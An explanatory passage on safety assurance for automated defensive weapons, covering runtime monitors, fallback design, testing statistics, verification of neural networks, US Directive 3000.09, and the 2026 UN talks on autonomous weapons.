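*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that pulls the aircraft up at the wrong moment can cause an accident. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing during landing or aerial refuelling, or when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on.

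To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, test pilots flew at the ground from many angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these flights that a recovery is acceptable if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still miss the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

False recoveries matter because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. Real emergencies are rare. Wetsig reports in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that the system saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020, or fewer than two aircraft a year. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 times a year and the system wrongly took over on 1 flight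 in 10,000, pilots would experience 12 false recoveries a year, several times the number of real ones.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Neither account counts unnecessary recoveries in service, so the evidence that they are rare comes mainly from flight tests and pilots' opinions. The US Navy will also fit the system to two types of jet, Aviation Week reports. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

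The tests also showed a drawback of human control. Mark Skoog, who worked on them, said in an account collected by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of height if the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds. Pilots can still interrupt a recovery, because a system that nobody can overrule is dangerous when its map or navigation is wrong.

### Five checks before a shot

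A monitor for a weapon, such as a gun that protects a harbour base from drones, would examine each shot that the main software proposes.

| Check | Limit | Nearby drone | Police helicopter | Lost track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | 20° to 110°, over the sea | 75° | 60° | 90° |
| Speed | 150 to 700 km/h | 190 km/h | 210 km/h | 400 km/h |
| Identification | No friendly reply, no matching flight plan, and IFF known to be working | Passes | Matches a flight plan | Passes |
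| Age of data | Latest radar measurement less than 0.5 s old | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 3 s |
| Time remaining | A person must authorise if there is time to ask | No time to ask | No time to ask | No time to ask |
| Result | | May fire | Blocked | Blocked |

The helicopter is in the sector and flies as fast as a drone, so only its flight plan prevents the weapon from firing at it. The target whose track was lost could be 330 metres from its last measured position, and firing there might hit something else. The monitor compares a few numbers with limits that people can read and debate beforehand, so it does not need to analyse the main software's reasons for firing.

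The last check is the hardest to set. Auto GCAS can wait almost until the last moment because its designers expected the recovery to succeed in about 98% of cases. An interceptor misses much more often, so in the earlier worked raid, waiting for the last possible shot would raise leakage from 2.7% to 30%. But the defence could spend its first 15 seconds tracking the missile and asking an operator without losing any of its three shots. The monitor can require authorisation during those 15 seconds and apply a default afterwards.

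A monitor also needs a rule for ending a block. Suppose a light aircraft flies at about the minimum speed, and measurement errors put it at 148 km/h one second and 152 the next. A monitor that lifts its block as soon as a check passes would allow the gun to fire every other second. The alternative, called latching, keeps the block in place until a separate condition is met, such as a person clearing the track or ten clean measurements in a row.

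Sha and colleagues suggest measuring a safety margin by counting the dangerous steps between normal operation and an accident. A child-proof medicine bottle adds one step, because the user must push the cap down before turning it. At Karbala in 2003, the order to ready the launchers was the only step left between a false track and a launch. A monitor adds a step only if it can block a shot that every other part of the system would allow.

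Commanders may use up that margin by taking more risks. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots would fly more aggressively if they trusted Auto GCAS to save them. A commander with a monitor might similarly leave a gun in automatic mode near an air route. The monitor should supplement the old precautions, at least until it has a long record of its own.

### When holding fire is not safe

Runtime assurance normally relies on a fallback that stays safe for as long as necessary. A car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a stable orbit. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which applies Simplex to autonomous vehicles, requires the designer to clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

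When an unidentified object approaches, nobody can say whether firing or holding fire is safe, because the object could be an airliner or a missile. Auto GCAS can switch itself off when it detects a fault, which leaves the pilot no worse off than before the system existed, but a weapon that does so during an attack leaves people undefended. The weapon's fallback therefore has to depend on the threat and the place, as it does for a crew that cannot reach headquarters.

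| Situation | Fallback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a training range | Cut the firing circuit | Lost training time |
| Missile battery beside an open airport | Hold fire, sound the alarm and ask a person | A real missile may hit |
| Warship, fast low track from the enemy's coast | A separate gun with simple fixed rules fires within a sector clear of friendly ships | The gun cannot recognise friendly aircraft |
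| Town under rocket attack | Fire at every rocket predicted to land near homes, without ranking them | Wasted interceptors |

The warship's fallback is the only one that closely resembles the original Simplex design, because its complex system hands over to a simpler one that can also fire. Unlike a parked car, the simple gun can still make a terrible mistake, so commanders accept it as a fallback only for one area and one kind of threat.

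Some actions are worth taking even when the object may not be hostile. An alarm can send people to shelter, and a ship can turn to aim more of its weapons at the object. Releasing chaff is usually harmless, although in 1991 a friendly Phalanx fired at chaff from the battleship Missouri. The monitor can allow these actions on much weaker evidence than it requires for a shot.

### Losing one part at a time

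Graceful degradation means that a system loses abilities step by step as its parts fail, instead of stopping or carrying on unchanged. A battery with every sensor working might be allowed to engage missiles automatically. If IFF becomes unreliable, it could restrict automatic fire to objects faster than any aircraft. If the tracks become doubtful, it could stop automatic fire and only sound alarms. The crew must be able to see which level applies, and must practise at each one so that they don't first experience the lower levels during an attack.

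The simplest way to detect a failed computer is a watchdog timer. The software must send it a signal at short intervals, for example every 100 milliseconds. If the signal stops, the timer restarts the computer or cuts the firing circuit. The timer needs its own hardware. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor and the simple controller, there is no backup left.

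A watchdog cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. The Patriot at Dhahran would have sent every signal on time while searching the wrong part of the sky. Catching that fault requires a "reasonableness check", as Hobbs and colleagues call it. In the earlier example, the computer calculated that a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second would move 2,687 metres in one second. A few lines of code could have compared that distance with speed multiplied by time and raised an alarm.

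Checks of this kind need information that the main software has not corrupted. Near Tehran in 2020, the missile unit's directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so a monitor using the same directions would also have placed the airliner in the wrong sector. A separate compass could have exposed the error.

Running a second copy of the software does not protect against programming mistakes, because both copies contain the same ones. A second program written by a different team helps less than one might expect. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Across a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because some inputs are difficult for everybody.

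Even a small share of common errors removes much of the benefit of a second program. Suppose two programs each make a dangerous error once in 100 cases. If the errors are independent, the programs fail together once in 10,000 cases. If one error in ten has a shared cause, they fail together about once in 900 cases, or 11 times as often.

Separately written programs can make the same mistake if they share flawed requirements. In 2003, the Patriot system's description of an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending Tornado jet. If two teams had programmed that description perfectly, both programs would still have approved the shot. Sha and colleagues recommend adding a second method that meets the same need in a different way, as an oxygen mask does when an aircraft loses cabin pressure. In a drone defence, one program could classify targets by radar track and another by their shape in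 a camera image. If the two disagree and there is time, a person can decide.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a weapon passes n tests without wrongly firing. If its true failure rate per test is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

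The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Chance that a weapon failing 1 time in 1,000 has such a record |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. If engineers change the software after the failure, the old trials are no longer direct evidence about the new version.

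Nobody can afford 30,000 live interceptions, which would cost 60 to 300 billion dollars at 2 to 10 million dollars per interceptor. But a team can test for wrongful shots without interceptors by connecting the software to a working radar, disconnecting the launchers, and recording every object at which the software would have fired. The 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003 would have been enough for such a test.

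The test conditions matter as much as the number of tests. Thirty thousand airliners on the same route in clear weather mostly repeat one test, and they show little about how the software would handle a damaged jet returning at night with a broken transponder, or two radars interfering with each other. Testers should deliberately include such cases and report a separate result for each. Even then, the bound applies only to conditions like those tested, and an enemy will look for different ones.

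Testing the main software and its monitor separately takes about as many tracks as testing them together, unless engineers invent mistakes for the monitor to catch. Suppose the main software is wrong about 1 track in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors, so that 1 track in 100,000 leads to a wrongful shot. Testing the whole system for that rate would take 300,000 clean trials. Testing the parts would take 3,000 trials for the software and 300 for the monitor, but the monitor's trials require 300 genuine mistakes by the main software, which take about 300,000 tracks to collect at one per 1,000. If engineers use invented mistakes instead, they are assuming that these resemble the real ones.

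### Simulation and proof

A simulator can run 30,000 engagements overnight and include attacks too dangerous to stage, but it contains its builders' assumptions. Suppose each simulated engagement lasts two minutes and begins with a fresh start of the software. The engagements would total 1,000 hours, far more than the 100 hours the Patriot at Dhahran had been running. Even so, the Patriot's clock error would never have moved the search area by more than about 23 centimetres, because the error grew only while the software ran without a restart. Engineers can reduce the problem by replaying recordings from real radars and checking whether the simulator reproduces known accidents.

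Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input within a stated range, including those that no tester would think of. It suits the five-check monitor because the monitor makes only a few comparisons. Engineers can prove that the monitor never permits a shot outside the sector, as long as the measured direction is correct. They must separately calculate the monitor's longest possible running time.

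Proofs about neural networks are much harder. In many networks each artificial neuron either passes a signal on or blocks it, so 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues nonetheless proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size. For example, they showed that a network never produced advice to turn sharply in certain situations. Some of the proofs took many hours of computing.

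Those networks had only a few inputs, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could specify the correct answers. A camera image has many thousands of inputs, and nobody can write a formula for all images that contain a Shahed. Engineers can prove that slightly brightening one picture won't change the network's answer, but the proof doesn't show whether that answer was right, and it doesn't apply to other pictures.

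Many engineers therefore check the neural network's commands before they are carried out, instead of proving in advance that the network is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that even the fallback controller needs no advance proof if the system checks each plan before using it. In simulations, their method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires no guarantees about its high-performance controller.

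The difficulty then lies in the fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers know the region from which the fallback can recover. Underestimating that region makes the monitor interfere too often, and overestimating it makes the monitor act too late. The paper also describes systems that check plans while running and return to a stored safe plan if the check takes too long. A defensive weapon can use that method to keep its gun out of a forbidden sector, but it has no stored plan that is safe whether the approaching object is a missile or an airliner.

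### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to fit this description and cites the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of two space shuttles as examples of failure despite many safeguards. Scharre adds that weapons of the same type may share a flaw, so many could fail at once.

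According to high-reliability theory, people can make complex systems very safe if they keep working at it. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where accidents were rare despite the dangerous work. They found constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation.

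The record of air defence supports Perrow's description of how accidents happen, because safety measures and improvements have contributed to them. At Dhahran, a half-finished repair did harm only because crews also ran the system for days. At Karbala, a rule meant to prevent wrongful shots combined with automatic mode and a false or misclassified track to cause one.

The record suggests that these accidents may have been preventable. The Army had Israeli data on the clock error two weeks before the Scud hit. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before White's jet was lost, and operators on the Gettysburg knew about the IFF faults before the watch changed. These warnings did not reach the people who needed them or did not lead to action, although a high-reliability organisation is supposed to be good at passing on warnings and acting on them.

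But such reliability is fragile. Aircraft carriers were among the theory's main examples, yet the Gettysburg was guarding one when its crew shot down a friendly jet, after little joint training. Missile crews also have fewer chances to learn from experience than carrier deck crews, who practise their dangerous task many times a day and quickly see their mistakes. A missile crew may serve for years without firing at a real target. Realistic simulations, recordings and reports of near misses can replace only some of that experience.

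The number of accidents cannot settle the dispute. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties could be the inevitable failures that Perrow predicted, or a low rate that better training would have lowered further. His theory is hard to disprove because it includes no expected accident rate. But a designer who trusts the organisation to prevent accidents may not limit how much the software can do before a person notices a failure, so it is still safer to assume that the software will eventually fail.

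The safeguards that follow from the two theories also depend on how quickly the weapon fires. On the Gettysburg, 92 seconds passed between the shots, which was enough time for a well-drilled crew to stop the second. A vehicle protection system that fires within milliseconds gives its crew no time to intervene, so its safety depends on limits that engineers set and test beforehand.

Scharre's warning about shared flaws applies at any speed. An army can reduce that risk by installing new software in one of two overlapping batteries first and keeping the old version in the other. If the new version is faulty, the neighbouring battery can still defend the area. While both versions are in use, the army can compare their outputs for the same tracks.

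## Rules for weapons that must react in seconds

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so designers must follow safety limits and tests like those above only where a government requires them. The United States has published detailed rules that require human judgement, realistic testing, and limits on time and area, but exempt most defensive weapons from the strictest review. At the United Nations, governments agreed on the elements of an international text in September 2026, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

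### What the US directive counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. It replaced a 2012 version.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks each target, or one specific group of targets | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
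| Autonomous | The weapon does, once somebody has activated it | Bagnet, if it works as its maker describes |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon does, but an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Phalanx in automatic mode |

A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. A captain who sets a gun to fire at any incoming missile has therefore not selected a target. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot make the operator's selection.

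A homing weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that its seeker will find only the chosen target. The interceptor drone tested near Kharkiv would qualify if its crew kept other drones out of the camera's view. So a weapon's category can depend on how its crew uses it as well as on its software. Just Security, a law and policy journal, has published criticism that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

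The definition of supervision fits vehicle protection systems poorly, because nobody can stop a shot that takes milliseconds. Whether such a system counts as supervised depends on how much damage from one wrong shot is acceptable, and the directive gives no figure.

### Human judgement, time and area

The directive requires all these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to authorise each shot. A captain also exercises judgement by deciding when to switch on a gun and in which sector it may fire.

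The directive's limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, reads the directive as ruling out weapons with no limits in time and geography (Scharre, 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*).

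An interceptor drone that has lost its target can follow this rule by disarming its explosive and coming down in an empty area. The rule is harder to apply when a missile will arrive before an operator can answer, because ending the engagement would let the missile hit. The directive allows for this problem by calling for developers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It explicitly does not call for the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

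But the directive sets no maximum response time. A defence that always fires too late causes no unintended engagements, so its slowness breaks the rules only if the mission's objectives specify a response time.

The directive also requires operators' screens to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such a screen might have prevented the shootdown at Karbala in 2003.

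Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly. After the first operational tests, developers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed forces must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require new tests. That rule would have applied to Patriot in 1991, when the Army had changed how it used the system.

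The directive does not set a required number of tests or a maximum error rate. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set under the supervision of the department's head of research and engineering.

### The lighter review for defensive weapons

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the weapon's legality.

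A defensive weapon can skip this senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop it.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, rather than people.
- It is for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

The weapon can be located away from the base it defends if a network connects them. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

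Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and ordinary approval. Their developers must record why the exemption applies, and commanders cannot use them in other ways without specific approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the testing requirements, in cases of urgent military need.

The exemption has a good reason, since a rule that slowed the purchase of ship defences could lead to deaths. But it covers weapons like Patriot and Phalanx, which were involved in many of the accidents above. Their records show that a defensive purpose does not make a weapon low-risk, particularly where friendly aircraft are common.

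The directive does not define "time-critical" either. One workable definition is that the time budget is shorter than a trained crew needs to authorise a shot. By that test, the fast missile in the time-budget example at the start would be time-critical, but the slow drone would not. A large swarm of slow drones could still qualify as a saturation attack.

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

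CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the definition to cover the whole chain of sensors, software and weapons. That would suit air defence, where a faulty computer can send wrong data to a weapon elsewhere.

In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance intended to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The 2023 directive's testing requirements apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so a faster purchase would not excuse developers from testing it.

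### What governments agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument, but it is not a treaty.

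In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari quotes a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator.

A weapon can meet this definition even if its purpose is defensive. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded before the definition was adopted that the test was what a system could do, not what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, he also explained that the group had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them. The definition probably covers Phalanx, because it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, as it did in 1996. It is less clear whether the definition covers a gun that can engage only incoming shells, since destroying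 a shell does not normally kill anyone.

The chair also explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the "specific group of targets", for example by identifying one formation. A class of objects from which the weapon picks its own targets does not count. The US directive makes almost the same distinction, so "any incoming missile" is a class under both texts.

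Sari worries that the definition is too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon, but the final version covers components "operating together". A distant radar might then need a legal review simply because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. The broader definition has some value for safety, because faults in a data link and a radar plane helped to mislead the crew of the Gettysburg, and a review of the ship's missiles alone would have missed them.

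### Predictability and reliability in the UN text

At a meeting in January 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. On 3 September, the day before the report was adopted, Armenia welcomed the latest draft for keeping safeguards on reliability and bias.

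The chair weakened a related requirement in that draft. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Presenting the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

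It matters who must be able to understand the weapon, because its engineers may understand it when its crew does not, as probably happened at Karbala. A stricter rule would require the people who activate and operate the weapon to understand it, and an examiner could test whether they do.

The report also calls for control and human judgement to ensure that weapons comply with the law. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

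### The November conference and the main positions

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward".

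Turkey supports weapons that protect themselves at speed. Before the September report was adopted, it stated for the record that the text allows autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits a person has authorised beforehand. It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control at every phase. The United States favours voluntary norms. Russia considers existing law sufficient, wants each state to choose its own methods of human control, and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war.

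Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation. These rules could still allow a ship's gun that fires at missiles. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep four paragraphs of prohibitions in the draft. The chair then removed one of them because some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

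Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a binding treaty and counts 98 states that support one or are open to negotiating one. JURIST reports that the coalition criticized the November decision, saying it delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the US directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Some legal scholars see no need for a general ban. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, argued in 2013 that even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers could be lawful in a place without civilians. On this view, unreliability limits where armed forces may use a weapon but does not make the weapon illegal.

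Schmitt and the ICRC disagree less than they seem to, because an unreliable weapon can still be predictable. If tests show that a gun mistakes one helicopter in 50 for a drone, its commander can keep it away from helicopters. If nobody knows what the gun will mistake for a drone, the commander can use it safely only in the rare places where any mistake would be harmless. Schmitt's argument therefore works best when testers have identified how a weapon fails, while the ICRC's proposed ban is aimed at weapons for which they cannot do so.

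### When somebody must verify the target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. The protocol counts defensive acts of violence against an enemy as attacks. The United States and Turkey have not joined it.

When a weapon selects its own targets, the duty to verify targets can be read as applying at either of two times. On the first reading, the commander decides on the attack by activating the weapon, and must verify beforehand that whatever it is likely to engage will be a lawful target. On the second, each particular object must be verified, so verification has to happen when the weapon selects it.

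Verification at activation is a forecast. If protected aircraft that would pass the weapon's checks turn up independently at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one appears is

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × time active).

Suppose that one such aircraft a month comes near a ship's gun in open sea. Suppose also that one flight in 100 near an airport would pass the checks of a counter-drone weapon. At an airport with 20 flights an hour, that would be one flight every five hours on average.

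| Weapon | Active for 10 minutes | Active for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in open sea | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Counter-drone weapon near an airport | 3.3% | 99% |

Both readings can allow the ship's gun to fire. A captain who switches it on for ten minutes during a missile attack can be almost certain that no protected aircraft will meet its criteria for firing. The second reading requires a check of each object, but an automatic check may be the only feasible one when a missile is seconds away. That reading would forbid the shot only if it required a person to do the checking. The captain's case is much weaker if the gun stays on all day, or if the ship is in waters like those around the Stark, which friendly aircraft crossed daily.

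Near the airport, the first reading rules out leaving the weapon on all day while flights continue. The second allows it to stay on if somebody checks each object before the weapon fires. An operator with 90 seconds has time to compare a slow drone with the list of flights, so that check is feasible and the law would require it.

If a drone appears from behind a ridge and leaves 10 seconds to respond, an operator cannot verify it in time. But "everything feasible" can also include earlier steps, such as putting a radar on the ridge, loading the flight plans into the weapon's computer or asking the authorities to close the airport. Lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping verification if the commander could have taken these steps and did not.

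### Which rules an inspector could check

Some of these rules describe things that an inspector can measure or look up, but others depend on terms that nobody has defined precisely enough to test.

| Rule | What an inspector could check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the intended time and area | Recorded times and positions of each engagement | Nothing, if the commander wrote the limits down |
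| Test again after changes | Test records for each software version | How much testing gives "sufficient confidence" |
| Let operators stop the weapon | Seconds from a fault to the last shot | "Unacceptable" damage |
| Skip the senior review only for certain attacks | Time budget and crew response time | "Time-critical" |
| Make the weapon's effects understandable | Operators' answers in an examination | Who must understand them, and how well |
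| Verify targets | Which checks ran before each shot | "Feasible" |
| Allow human judgement | How often crews stop planted mistakes | "Appropriate" |

A government could use its purchase contracts to fill several of these gaps without waiting for a treaty. It could define "sufficient confidence" as a set number of varied trials without a wrongful shot, and "unacceptable damage" as more than a set number of rounds fired after an operator presses stop.

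"Appropriate" human judgement is harder to quantify, because it also involves a moral view about who should decide to kill. Testers can still measure whether supervision has any effect. In a simulation, they could hide friendly aircraft among missiles and count how many aircraft the crew saves without letting missiles through. If a trained crew saves few aircraft, the weapon needs tighter limits on where and when it may be active.
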